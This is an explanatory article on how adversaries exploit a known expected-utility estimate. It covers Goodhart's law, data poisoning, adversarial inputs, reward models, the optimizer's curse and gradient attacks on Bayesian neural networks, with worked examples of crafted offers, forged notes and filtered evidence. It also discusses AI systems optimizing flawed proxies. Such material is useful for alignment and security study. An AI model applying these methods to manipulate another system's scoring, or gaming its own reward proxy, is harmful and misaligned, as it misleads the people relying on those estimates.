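# How adversaries exploit a known expected-utility estimate

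## What is an expected-utility estimate, and who would exploit it?

An expected-utility estimate is a single figure for how good an option is. An agent, whether a person, an organisation or an AI system, uses one when it is unsure what counts as good. It scores each option under several candidate accounts of what is valuable and averages the scores, giving more weight to the more probable accounts. It then chooses the option with the highest average.

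Other people and machines may know that average, or enough about it to predict it. A bidder who knows how a buyer scores bids can write a bid to fit the score, without lying or breaking into the buyer's computer. Theoretical work on this behaviour comes mainly from decision theory and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Most of the experiments come from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data.

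### The estimate and its parts

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of rational choice holds that a decision-maker ought to pick the act with the highest expected utility. In one of the entry's examples, a cook decides whether to crack one more egg into an omelette, which will be large if the egg is fresh but ruined if it is rotten.

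The cook is unsure about the egg but quite sure about wanting an omelette. An agent can also be unsure about what is worth wanting. It then works with several value hypotheses, each a utility function that might correctly describe how good every outcome is. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives these hypotheses before seeing any evidence.

Evidence changes the probabilities. The standard rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out under the name of conditionalization, is to drop to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out and to scale up the rest by a common factor until they again sum to one. Evidence about values seldom rules out a whole hypothesis. In that case the rule comes down to multiplying each prior probability by the probability of the evidence on that hypothesis, and then rescaling. The new probabilities are the posterior.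 With posterior probabilities p₁ to pₙ and utility functions U₁ to Uₙ, the expected-utility estimate of an option a is

E(a) = p₁U₁(a) + p₂U₂(a) + … + pₙUₙ(a).

The expected-utility estimate is also called the posterior-mean estimate because it averages over the posterior. When an option's outcome is itself uncertain, each Uᵢ(a) is an expected utility, as in the omelette example.

For example, an assistant might look after a garden without knowing whether the owner wants it tidy or wants wildlife. It starts by giving each possibility a probability of 0.5. It then sees the owner leave a patch of nettles standing, which it would expect with probability 0.2 if the owner wants tidiness and 0.6 if the owner wants wildlife. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.1 and 0.3, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a posterior of 0.25 for tidiness and 0.75 for wildlife.

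| Option | Value if the owner wants tidiness (0.25) | Value if the owner wants wildlife (0.75) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mow everything | 10 | −6 | −2 |
| Mow only the paths | 4 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Leave the garden alone | −4 | 8 | 5 |

Mowing only the paths wins, although neither hypothesis on its own would put it first.

### Why an agent would average

The case for averaging over objectives starts from the concern that any single objective may be wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observed that people write a reward function with particular training situations in mind, and that the same function may lead to bad behaviour in other situations, such as on a new type of terrain. They proposed that the machine treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, infer the true objective from it, and make risk-averse plans.

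Moral philosophers have a parallel debate about how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is true. The simplest policy, known as My Favorite Theory, is to follow the most probable theory and ignore the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a case against it. Suppose you think it 49% likely that some species of animal has moral standing, and you could do something that helps a human very slightly but harms those animals massively. Following the most probable theory may mean going ahead, which looks reckless. Averaging across the theories, which philosophers call moral hedging, takes account of how much is at stake on each theory as well as how probable it is. In the garden example, an assistant that followed only the wildlife hypothesis would leave everything uncut, gaining 2 points if that hypothesis is true but losing 8 if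 the other is.

Averaging requires a common scale. A person's preferences fix a utility function only up to a choice of unit and zero point, much as you can state the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the assistant multiplied the tidiness column by ten, the preferences on that hypothesis would stay the same, but mowing everything would now have the highest expected utility, 20.5. Philosophers have proposed several ways to compare value across theories but haven't agreed on one. Whoever builds the agent must still choose a scale, and an outsider would have to find out that choice too.

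AI researchers have built this kind of uncertainty into assistance games, in which a human and a machine work towards a goal that only the human knows. The robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps a posterior over candidate goals and updates it after each human action, and the two act together to maximize expected return. Most early work used small grid worlds with around ten candidate goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) raised the number of goals to about 10⁴⁰⁰. Both players share one reward function, so neither has a reason to mislead the other, but a third party with its own goal would.

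### Goodhart's law and its adversarial form

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. Later writers apply this to any proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the true goal. An expected-utility estimate is a proxy too, since the agent optimises its average in place of whatever is in fact valuable. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, separated four ways in which a proxy can fail:

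- Regressional: whoever picks the highest score also picks out the error in the score, so the winner tends to be worse than it looks.
- Extremal: where scores are extreme, the world may be quite unlike the ordinary cases in which proxy and goal went together.
- Causal: proxy and goal may go together although the proxy does not bring the goal about, and then raising the proxy does nothing for the goal.
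- Adversarial: optimising a proxy gives other agents a reason to tie their own goals to it, and this breaks its link with the original goal.

Garrabrant illustrates all four types with height and skill at basketball. In the first three, height is the proxy and skill is the goal. For the regressional type, a random seven-foot person is probably a worse player than the best player, who is shorter. For the extremal type, the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. For the adversarial type, a hopeful player can lie about their height. In the causal example, height is the goal and skill is the proxy. Someone who wants to be taller notices that height and skill go together and takes up basketball, which does not make them taller.

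The model of the adversarial type has a true goal V, a proxy U, and another agent, A, with a different goal W. V and W depend on the same resources, so more of one tends to mean less of the other. If A knows that somebody is optimising U, A gains by arranging for the options with a large U to also have a large W. Large values of U then stop coinciding with large values of V.

In the garden example, V is what the owner really wants, W is a gardening firm's income, and the shared resource is the owner's money. A firm that knows the table knows it has to beat 5.5. It could offer a lawn treatment worth 8 for tidiness and 7 for wildlife, which averages 7.25, and attach a steep yearly fee that neither hypothesis includes. The assistant would accept the offer, even though its estimates for tidiness and wildlife would both be correct.

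An adversary deliberately looks for errors that would otherwise matter only by chance. Garrabrant adds that the adversarial type of Goodhart's law can exploit the extremal type, because it is easier to manipulate a few cases with extreme scores than to manipulate all of them. Testing may not help much because, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, adversaries have a reason to hold back until the test is over. They also ask whether anyone can trust a prior to foresee the faults of proposals "highly optimized to look good to that specific prior". In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski doubts that averaging over hypotheses defeats Goodhart's law, but Stuart Armstrong defends averaging in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*.

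Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, refined the adversarial type by asking whether the party that sets the metric, which they call the regulator, also offers incentives. In adversarial misalignment, the regulator offers none, and the agent selects first, knowing which metric the regulator will select on afterwards. In their model, the regulator's metric is its goal plus an extraneous quantity, M_R = G_R + X. The agent sees this and selects for the product of its own goal and that quantity, M_A = G_A · X. Among the states that survive the agent's selection, those with a large X tend to be good for the agent. When the regulator selects for a high M_R, it favours a large X and so advances the agent's goal along with its own. If X averages zero, the agent's metric is uncorrelated with the agent's goal over the full set of states. The correlation appears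 only among the states that the regulator picks, so a regulator who looked for it beforehand would not find it.

When the regulator does offer incentives, Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failures cobra effects. The name comes from a story, perhaps untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In the normal cobra effect, the agent finds a new way to cause a high score, as the breeders did. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects harder on the metric, which worsens regressional or extremal errors. The gardening firm with its fee is a case of adversarial misalignment. An assistant that paid firms a bonus for every point of score would risk cobra effects as well. These are all theoretical models of how the failure can happen, and they don't measure how often it does.

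### What an attacker can change, and what it needs to know

An attacker can manipulate the input the agent scores, the plan someone offers it, or the data behind the estimate. Attacks on inputs and data already have established terms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by stage, separating attacks on a finished model from attacks on its training.

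An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model. The altered input, called an adversarial example, closely resembles the original but makes the model give the output the attacker wants. NIST lists known cases, including stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed-limit signs. If the garden assistant judged results by camera, a firm might doctor the picture so that a fully mown garden registered as one with only its paths cut. Mowing everything would then score 5.5 instead of −2.

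A poisoning attack adds or alters records in the data used to produce the model or the posterior. Suppose the firm, which earns most from mowing everything, forges a note in which the owner asks for a close-cut lawn. The assistant thinks such a note is nine times as likely to come from a lover of tidiness as from a lover of wildlife, so its probability that the owner prefers tidiness to wildlife rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Mowing everything now scores 6 and mowing the paths scores 4.5. The assistant has done the arithmetic correctly, but because the note was forged, it cuts down the meadow.

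The firm does not need to falsify inputs or forge data to propose the lawn treatment with the yearly fee. It describes its plan truthfully but designed it with the score in mind. Garrabrant's model covers this case more naturally than the NIST scheme, which deals with predictive and generative models, not agents that choose among other people's proposals.

An attacker's success also depends on what it knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture. NIST calls this a very strong assumption and says analysts make it mainly to test a system against the worst case. A gray-box attacker knows part of the system, such as the architecture without the parameters, or the model without its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and may only be able to send queries and read the answers.

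An attacker with white-box knowledge of an expected-utility estimate knows the hypotheses, their common scale and the posterior, and so can compute the score of any option before offering it. Partial knowledge may be enough. A firm that knew the two columns of the garden table but not the probabilities could still offer its treatment with some confidence, because the treatment beats all three alternatives whenever the probability of tidiness is between about 0.08 and 0.86. Garrabrant suggests keeping the proxy secret as a partial remedy, and this range gives an idea of how much would have to stay secret.

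An adversary need not be malicious. In what NIST calls an integrity violation, the adversary tries to make a system produce predictions that suit the adversary, which may or may not hurt the system's owner badly. The gardening firm would be glad to see its customer happy, but it wants the fee, and the firm and the customer cannot both have that money.

### Reward models as learned estimates of value

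Few working AI systems carry an explicit list of value hypotheses. Many developers of language models rely instead on a reward model, a trained network that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, describes the usual procedure. People, or sometimes other models, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the records of these choices are the preference data. The network gives each answer a score r. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

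P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scoring network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then train a language model to earn high scores, or have it write many answers and keep the one that scores best. Both methods optimise a proxy, and the language model can learn to earn scores that the people who made the choices would not have given.

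*RewardUQ* and the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) both report that most reward models are single networks that give each answer a single score. Such a score resembles the judgment of one value hypothesis that fits the data well, without averaging over other hypotheses. An attack that fools such a model is therefore good evidence about learned scores in general, but only indirect evidence about posterior means.

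Ensembles come closer to an expected-utility estimate. Developers train several reward models, often from different random starting points, and use the mean score as the estimate and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. The mean weights every model equally, whereas a posterior would weight each model by how well it explains the data. Some researchers put a probability distribution over a reward model's parameters, but they typically limit it to a small part of the network, such as the final layer, because the full calculation is often intractable.

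## Why does averaging over value hypotheses not stop an adversary?

An agent that averages over value hypotheses gets an estimate equal to an option's expected true value if its posterior is right and the fact that somebody offered the option adds no evidence about what is valuable. This holds even when the agent picks the highest-scoring option out of thousands. An adversary can cheat such an agent on average only by breaking one of these conditions.

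### The independence condition

Suppose the true utility function U* is one of the agent's hypotheses, U₁ to Uₙ, and the agent holds data D. Somebody offers it an option a. Given the data and the offer, the expected value of U*(a) is

P(U₁ | D, offer)·U₁(a) + … + P(Uₙ | D, offer)·Uₙ(a)

= p₁U₁(a) + … + pₙUₙ(a) = E(a).

The first line is the definition of an expected value. The second line relies on the independence condition, which is that the offer does not change the probability of any hypothesis once the agent has taken its own data into account. In the garden example, the condition holds if the firm sends every household the same brochure, but it may fail if the firm has talked to the owner.

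The equality still holds for the option the agent chooses, because the agent works out its estimates from its data and the list of offers, so its choice adds nothing to what it already knows. Statisticians have long debated a version of this point. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, quote Philip Dawid's 1994 view that a posterior already reflects all the data, so "no further adjustment for selection is required". In their own set-up, the rule for selecting what to study may depend on the data and on chance, but not on the unknown quantity. An adversary who knows that quantity and uses it to select falls outside this set-up.

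The guarantee also holds only on average over everything the agent thinks possible. Rasines and Young give an example in which a researcher measures a quantity with some noise and reports it only if the measurement is positive. If the quantity is really −0.5, the measurement is positive 13% of the time. In those cases, a Bayesian interval meant to contain the truth 90% of the time contains it only about 57% of the time. The interval does better for other values of the quantity, which brings the average up to 90%.

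### The optimizer's curse

Cruder estimates go wrong even without an adversary. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers an analyst whose value estimates are unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. If the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, its true value will on average fall short of that estimate. In the paper's simplest illustration, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average. With thirty options the average overestimate is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

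*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let k be the chosen option and m the truly best one, with v for estimates and μ for true values. The agent chose k because its estimate was highest, so vₖ is at least vₘ. Option m is the best, so μₘ is at least μₖ. The surprise μₖ − vₖ is therefore at most μₘ − vₘ. Because the estimate of m is unbiased, μₘ − vₘ averages zero, so the average surprise is zero or negative. It is zero only if the agent is certain to pick the best option. When the true values are further apart, mistakes are rarer and the disappointment is smaller. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some faulty simulation figures but did not change this finding.

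Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of the evidence. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The jar auctions are clearer evidence of overbidding because nobody knew what the oil was worth.

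Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse can make people too optimistic about their decisions without making the decisions bad. It does produce bad decisions when some estimates are much noisier than others. In an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse*, five actions are worth 10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Another five are worth −20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100. An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimate will pick one of the bad five about nine times in ten.

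Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence, combine it with a prior using Bayes' rule, and rank the options by their posterior means. This pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, and the noisy ones most. Suppose the agent in Yudkowsky's example starts with a normal prior of mean −5 and standard deviation 15, which matches the ten true values. A noisy estimate of 200 drops to about −0.5, but a precise estimate of 12 only drops to 11.7, so the agent picks a good action. With the right prior, the average surprise is zero, as the two-line derivation shows. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that decisions also improve. The expected true value of any choice is its posterior mean, and no other rule can pick an option with a higher one.

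But the agent has to use all of its data. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, reworked a simulated trial of ten treatments in which the measurements were much noisier than the differences between treatments. If the best-looking treatment scores 3.25 and the analyst looks only at that score, its posterior mean is 0.65. If the analyst also accounts for its being the highest of ten, the mean falls to 0.40. An analyst who starts from all ten scores doesn't need this correction, because the scores already show which one is highest.

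### An offer from someone who knows more

An exact Bayesian with the right prior therefore has nothing to fear from a large menu of options, but may have a good deal to fear from the person who wrote it. Imagine an AI assistant that chooses a renovation plan for an old theatre. It gives a probability of 0.40 to the hypothesis that the owner cares most about capacity, 0.35 to comfort, and 0.25 to preserving the historic interior. Preservation is what the owner really wants. One builder offers an honest plan worth 6 whichever hypothesis is true. A rival, the attacker, offers to gut the building:

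| Plan | Capacity (0.40) | Comfort (0.35) | Preservation (0.25) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plan | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Attacker's plan | 20 | 20 | −30 | 7.5 |

The assistant chooses the attacker's plan, and the owner gets −30.

Whether the assistant was wrong to accept depends on why the builder made the offer. If the builder offers to gut every theatre, the independence condition holds. Three owners in four would be delighted, one in four would be horrified, and the average over many such jobs would match the estimate of 7.5. In that case, the assistant was right to accept and had bad luck. But if the builder knew what the owner wanted and designed the plan around it, the estimate was badly wrong.

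An attacker who always knows which hypothesis is true can do this to every owner. If the owner wants capacity, the attacker offers a plan worth −14 on capacity and 20 on the other two hypotheses, which averages 6.4. If the owner wants comfort, it offers a plan worth −19 on comfort and 20 on the other two, which averages 6.35. The assistant accepts every time. Over many owners, in the proportions the posterior gives, its estimates average about 6.7 and its results average −19.75. Its posterior and arithmetic are correct. It leaves out only the information in the offer itself, which it could use if it had some model of how the attacker picks plans.

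So knowing the estimate is not enough for the attack. Suppose a builder knows the assistant's whole posterior but knows no more than the assistant about what the owner wants. This builder knows that a plan scoring 6.1 will win, so it can offer that instead of a plan worth 10 and keep any extra benefit for itself. If the posterior is right, the owner still does no worse on average than with the honest plan.

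### Errors an attacker can look for

In practice the posterior will not be exactly right, and an attacker can exploit the error without knowing anything special about the owner. The attacker's plan beats the honest one whenever the probability of preservation is below 0.28. If a perfect analysis of the assistant's data would give 0.30 but a shortcut in the calculation gives 0.25, the assistant accepts a plan it should reject, given its own evidence. A builder who understands the same evidence better could find that plan by looking for places where the two calculations disagree.

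Estimation errors do little harm if they are small for every option. Suppose no estimate is ever more than ε away from the true value. Then the chosen option is worth at least its estimate minus ε, and no rejected option is worth more than the chosen option's estimate plus ε. The agent therefore loses at most 2ε, however cleverly someone designed the options. To cause a large loss, the attacker needs an option whose estimate is far off, such as the gutting plan, whose estimate is off by 37.5.

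A wide search, however, tends to find such options. Yudkowsky objects that Smith and Winkler's remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect knowledge of how noisy each estimate is, and that a search over very many options will find the places where either one is badly wrong. If the errors are independent and normal, the largest error grows slowly with the number of options. It averages about 3.2 standard deviations among a thousand options and about 4.9 among a million. But an attacker who knows how the agent goes wrong can design an option to exploit that fault without relying on chance.

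The prior is a likely source of error. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that under a very flat prior, which treats an enormous range of values as about equally likely, posterior means hardly differ from the raw estimates. This makes it puzzling that they escape the curse. The proof that they do assumes that actual outcomes follow the same distribution the agent uses in its calculation. If true values really were that spread out, the agent would seldom confuse a bad option with a good one. If they are closer together than the prior implies, the curse comes back. Rasines and Young also warn that a flat prior, which statisticians often use to express ignorance, is a strong assumption once selection is involved, because it implies that selection does little harm.

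The *AISC team report*, from a 2023 project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, reaches much the same conclusion by studying Goodhart's law. It shows that if the agent's beliefs are ideal, the estimate stays unbiased even at the action that maximises it. An agent with approximate beliefs is instead maximising a proxy for the ideal estimate, so Goodhart's law applies to that proxy. In one toy example, the amount of error varied at random from action to action. The actions with the highest proxy scores were mostly those with the largest errors, while actions with moderate scores tended to have better true values. An agent that wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere would still pick the action with the highest score.

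Not every imperfect proxy fails in this way. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody had yet written out convincing conditions for when this failure happens, but he gives a case where it doesn't. If two quantities are correlated and jointly normal, picking the highest value of one is still the best way to get a high value of the other. However, an attacker isn't limited to cases like that.

### Data the attacker has touched

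The derivation also assumes that the agent is right about how its data came about. The gardening firm broke that assumption by forging a note, but an attacker can also break it without forgery. Suppose the theatre assistant's evidence originally gave preservation a probability of 0.50, with about 0.27 for capacity and 0.23 for comfort. The gutting plan would then have scored −5.

Suppose the owner makes an admiring remark about a multiplex in any one conversation with probability 0.9 if they want capacity or comfort, and 0.3 if they want preservation. The builder talks to the owner every day until they make the remark, then accurately reports that remark and nothing else. This builder would eventually hear the remark under every hypothesis, so it is not evidence for any of them, and the probability of preservation should stay at 0.50. An assistant that assumes the remark came from a single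 conversation updates to 0.40 for capacity, 0.35 for comfort and 0.25 for preservation, which raises the plan's score to 7.5.

Daniel Yekutieli, whose work Rasines and Young discuss, worked out when a Bayesian has to correct for this kind of selection. If the unknown is fixed once and somebody then keeps drawing data until the data pass a test, the analyst must divide the probability of the data under each hypothesis by the probability of passing under that hypothesis. In the theatre example this means dividing 0.9 by 0.9 and 0.3 by 0.3, so the data favour neither hypothesis. The correction is easy for anyone who knows the data were filtered, but an attacker has a strong incentive to hide the filtering.

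### Which errors cancel

People often hope that averaging will wash out mistakes, as it does when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. It washes out some of them. Suppose now that none of the hypotheses is exactly right. The value that hypothesis i gives to an option can be split into the true value, an error s(a) that all the hypotheses share, and an error eᵢ(a) of its own:

Uᵢ(a) = U*(a) + s(a) + eᵢ(a).

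Averaging gives

E(a) = U*(a) + s(a) + p₁e₁(a) + … + pₙeₙ(a).

If the hypotheses' own errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the last part has standard deviation σ√(p₁² + … + pₙ²). This is 0.59σ with the theatre's weights and 0.1σ with a hundred equally weighted hypotheses. Averaging does not reduce the shared error s(a), however many hypotheses there are.

The gardening firm exploited an error that both hypotheses shared. Both left out its yearly fee and so overrated the offer. They also nearly agreed about the lawn treatment, so an assistant that treated disagreement between them as a warning sign would have seen little to worry about.

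Lu and Deng also split errors into a shared part and a separate part, but their shared part is common to all options rather than all hypotheses, and it is harmless. If every treatment in a trial looks better than it is by the same amount, their ranking stays correct. But an error that all hypotheses make about a single option changes the ranking, because it raises that option above the others.

An attacker can also search for options that the average overrates because independent errors happen to line up, though averaging makes these harder to find. If errors are normally distributed, a single hypothesis overrates about 1 option in 44 by 2σ or more, while the theatre assistant's average does so for only about 1 in 3,000. A builder with a dozen designs is unlikely to have one that the average overrates this much, but a builder who can run ten thousand designs through a copy of the estimate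 will probably find a few.

Errors shared by all the hypotheses often come with overconfidence. In a comment on *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019), Wei Dai asked about designers who assume that a certain kind of computation is neutral when it is in fact terrible, and who record no uncertainty about it. The machine is then certain of the wrong answer. Learning more does not necessarily help, because it can remove the AI's uncertainty without correcting the designers' mistake. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose designers have defined human values by some formula about human brains. While the AI is unsure what the formula implies, it listens to people's objections. Later it scans a brain and learns that the formula favours giving everyone heroin.

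Uncertainty about the true utility can cancel out, so that the agent still maximises the original proxy. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong writes the true utility as a known proxy plus an unknown correction, and supposes that each possible correction is as likely as its opposite. The corrections then average to zero, and an agent that maximises expected utility acts as it would with no uncertainty. Armstrong proposes also telling the agent that pushing the proxy to its maximum usually does harm. The corrections then no longer cancel, and the agent stops maximising the bare proxy. A commenter replied that the agent may just find a different extreme policy that the added fact does not cover. An attacker could also find such a policy and present it to the agent.

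### Demski against Armstrong

The fullest argument over whether averaging beats Goodhart's law was between alignment researchers Abram Demski and Stuart Armstrong in 2019. Armstrong had claimed in *Defeating Goodhart* that the problem goes away if designers account properly for all their uncertainty. In one example, a robot must cross a room full of unfamiliar objects, and its designers have told it only that it loses 100 points for running over a baby. A robot that took this literally would avoid the baby and smash everything else. Armstrong's robot treats the baby as one example of something valuable. It learns that people care about roughly one object in six, at 10 points each, and takes a route that loses 9 points for time and crushes only two objects, for an expected total of about −12.3. If people keep underestimating how many objects they will turn out to care about, the robot can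 learn that too and become more careful than they asked.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski retracts an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats at least regressional Goodhart. Demski asks why it would be safe to optimise a weighted mixture of roughly correct utility functions if it is dangerous to optimise one, since the mixture is itself just another roughly correct utility function. The mixture may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski sees this as a difference of degree.

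Demski also argues that an agent maximizing a mixture may choose an option that is worthless under the true hypothesis. Suppose every utility function runs from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight w. An option worth 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others scores 1 − w, while an option worth 1 on the true function and 0 on the others scores w. If w is below one half, the agent prefers the first option, which is worthless in reality. If w is above one half and an option worth 1 on the true function is available, the agent gets at least (2w − 1)/w of the maximum true utility. For w = 0.6, that guarantee is only a third.

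Armstrong replied in the comments that this worst case needs the true utility to be roughly linear in resources, which doesn't hold for many things people value. More of something else cannot make up for losing all of an essential such as friendship or freedom, and most good things add less benefit as their quantity grows. An agent that knows this will protect a little of everything. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong works through a model in which people care about five known variables and 100 unknown ones out of a list of 1,000. The agent has a budget of 1,000 units, and each variable rises with the square root of what the agent spends on it. If the agent considers only the known variables, it puts 200 units into each and none into the rest. If it takes the true utility to be the lowest of the 105 variables that matter, it spreads its spending widely. It even spends on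 variables that take forty times as many units to raise, once there are about 40 of them, because the chance that people care about at least one is then close to 99%.

The theatre example shows how much difference diminishing returns could make. Suppose no plan can be worth more than some cap on the false hypotheses, and the honest plan is still worth 6. The worst plan that the attacker can get past the assistant then depends on the cap and on the weight of the true hypothesis:

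| Weight of the true hypothesis | Lowest true value, cap of 20 | Lowest true value, cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −120 | −30 |
| 0.25 | −36 | −6 |
| 0.50 | −8 | 2 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 4.3 |

Halving the cap cuts the possible loss in the original example from 36 to 6. Steep losses leave the figures in the table unchanged, but the attacker does much less physical damage in reaching −36, perhaps removing one painted ceiling instead of gutting the building. Both protections work only if the agent's hypotheses already include the caps and the steep losses.

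Demski granted that such information helps and suggested another reason for hope. Hypotheses with substantial weight have all had to fit the same data, so they should agree about a lot, and it should be hard to satisfy most of them while entirely failing one. This seems right, but hypotheses that fit the same data will also tend to share whatever mistakes the data encouraged.

They disagreed most about realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. Bayesian guarantees generally depend on it. Demski points out that without it, an agent's beliefs may never converge, and the agent may keep overestimating without learning to correct the error. Demski would rather require calibration, meaning that nobody could improve the estimates by systematically moving them up or down. But even a well-calibrated learner has had little experience with the extreme options an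 attacker will offer.

Armstrong agreed that the argument needs realizability and proposed to secure it by definition. A fixed procedure would construct people's values from observations of them, given certain assumptions about how behaviour reveals values. Whatever utility function it produced would count as the true one, so a large enough set of hypotheses would include the truth. Demski doubted that anyone could work with so large a set, and that people have exact utility functions. A very large set also gives each hypothesis a tiny weight, so the agent depends even more on there being hypotheses close to the true one that assign low utility to a bad plan. An attacker might exploit the definition itself by finding plans that score well under the constructed utility function but that the people concerned would hate.

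Armstrong never offered any of this as a defence against other agents. *Defeating Goodhart* distinguishes an AI that takes the estimate as its own goal from an employee whose boss uses the estimate to reward them. For the employee, Armstrong writes, a complicated goal "just gives it more opportunities to misbehave". A commenter asked how the model with 1,000 variables dealt with adversaries who notice where the agent is spending and divert some of the benefit, and the reply was "It doesn't, not really." A comment on Armstrong's later essay, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, describes a driver crossing a minefield laid by an enemy. Ordinary probabilities would be enough if the driver could predict where the mines are, but the driver needs game theory if the enemy lays them where they will do the most harm. Demski also thinks that adversarial cases call for some randomness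 in the agent's choices.

### What averaging still buys

Averaging does give some protection. An assistant that followed only its most probable hypothesis, capacity, would accept any plan worth more than 6 for capacity, including one worth 7 for capacity and −100 each for comfort and preservation. The theatre assistant, which averages over its hypotheses, scores that plan at −57.2 and rejects it.

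If no plan can be worth more than 20 on any hypothesis, an attacker who wants a plan worth −30 on some hypotheses needs it to score well on others with a combined probability of more than 72%. In the theatre, only capacity and comfort together exceed that, at 75%, so the attack works against an owner who wants preservation and fails against one who wants capacity or comfort. Adding hypotheses that really differ from one another would make the attack harder still, but adding near-copies would not, because a plan that scored well on one copy would probably score well on all of them.

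This protection depends on the cap. If nothing limits how large a value can be, the attacker can target a very improbable hypothesis. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.01 adds 10 points to the score of any plan worth 1,000 on that hypothesis, enough to beat the honest plan even if gutting the theatre loses 3 points across all the other hypotheses. This attack would never work on an assistant that followed only its most probable hypothesis. Rescaling all the utility functions to the same limited range prevents the attack, but it has to be done before the attacker proposes a plan.

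## Do Bayesian neural networks resist adversarial inputs?

The attackers in the theatre and garden examples worked on small tables of value hypotheses. To run the same test on a trained system, researchers need one whose output is an average over a posterior, such as a Bayesian neural network. This kind of network has a probability distribution over sets of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas an ordinary neural network has one fixed set. To make a prediction, it draws many sets of weights from the posterior, computes an output with each, and averages the outputs.

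Each set of weights amounts to a hypothesis about something like which digit a picture shows, not about what is valuable. But the average over these hypotheses has the same form as an expected-utility estimate, so an attacker can try to exploit it in the same way. By 2021, several papers treated it as well known that this averaging protects a network from adversarial examples. Much of the experimental support for that belief turned out to rest on coding errors.

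### Following the slope of an average

Suppose a network reads handwritten digits and an attacker wants it to misread a 7. The attacker looks for an altered picture x′ that makes the averaged prediction as wrong as possible, while no pixel differs from the original picture x by more than a small amount ε:

maximise L(average of f(x′, w) over the posterior, correct label), with |x′ − x| ≤ ε.

Here f(x′, w) is the network's prediction with weights w, and the loss L is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse.

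Trying every possible change would take far too long, so most attackers use the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for each pixel. If the slope is positive, brightening that pixel raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the slopes once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the slopes after each one and keeping each pixel's total change within ε. PGD is usually the stronger attack because the slopes change as the image changes.

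A Bayesian network's robustness to this kind of attack depends on how often its hypotheses have slopes that cancel when averaged. Suppose each hypothesis predicts a weighted sum of an input's features. The average prediction is then also a weighted sum, and its coefficients are the posterior means. If these are 3 and 4, they form a vector of length 5, and a change to the input of length 0.2 can move the prediction by up to 0.2 × 5 = 1. The posterior's spread around those means makes no difference, so an agent that is very unsure of the coefficients can be just as easy to manipulate. But if half the posterior gives a feature a coefficient of 4 and the other half gives it −4, the average is zero, and changing that feature does not affect the prediction.

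### The argument that the slopes cancel

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that the slopes cancel completely in an idealised limit. A small picture of a digit has 784 pixels, and nearly all combinations of 784 brightness values look like static. Their argument starts from the fact that recognisable digits lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible pictures.

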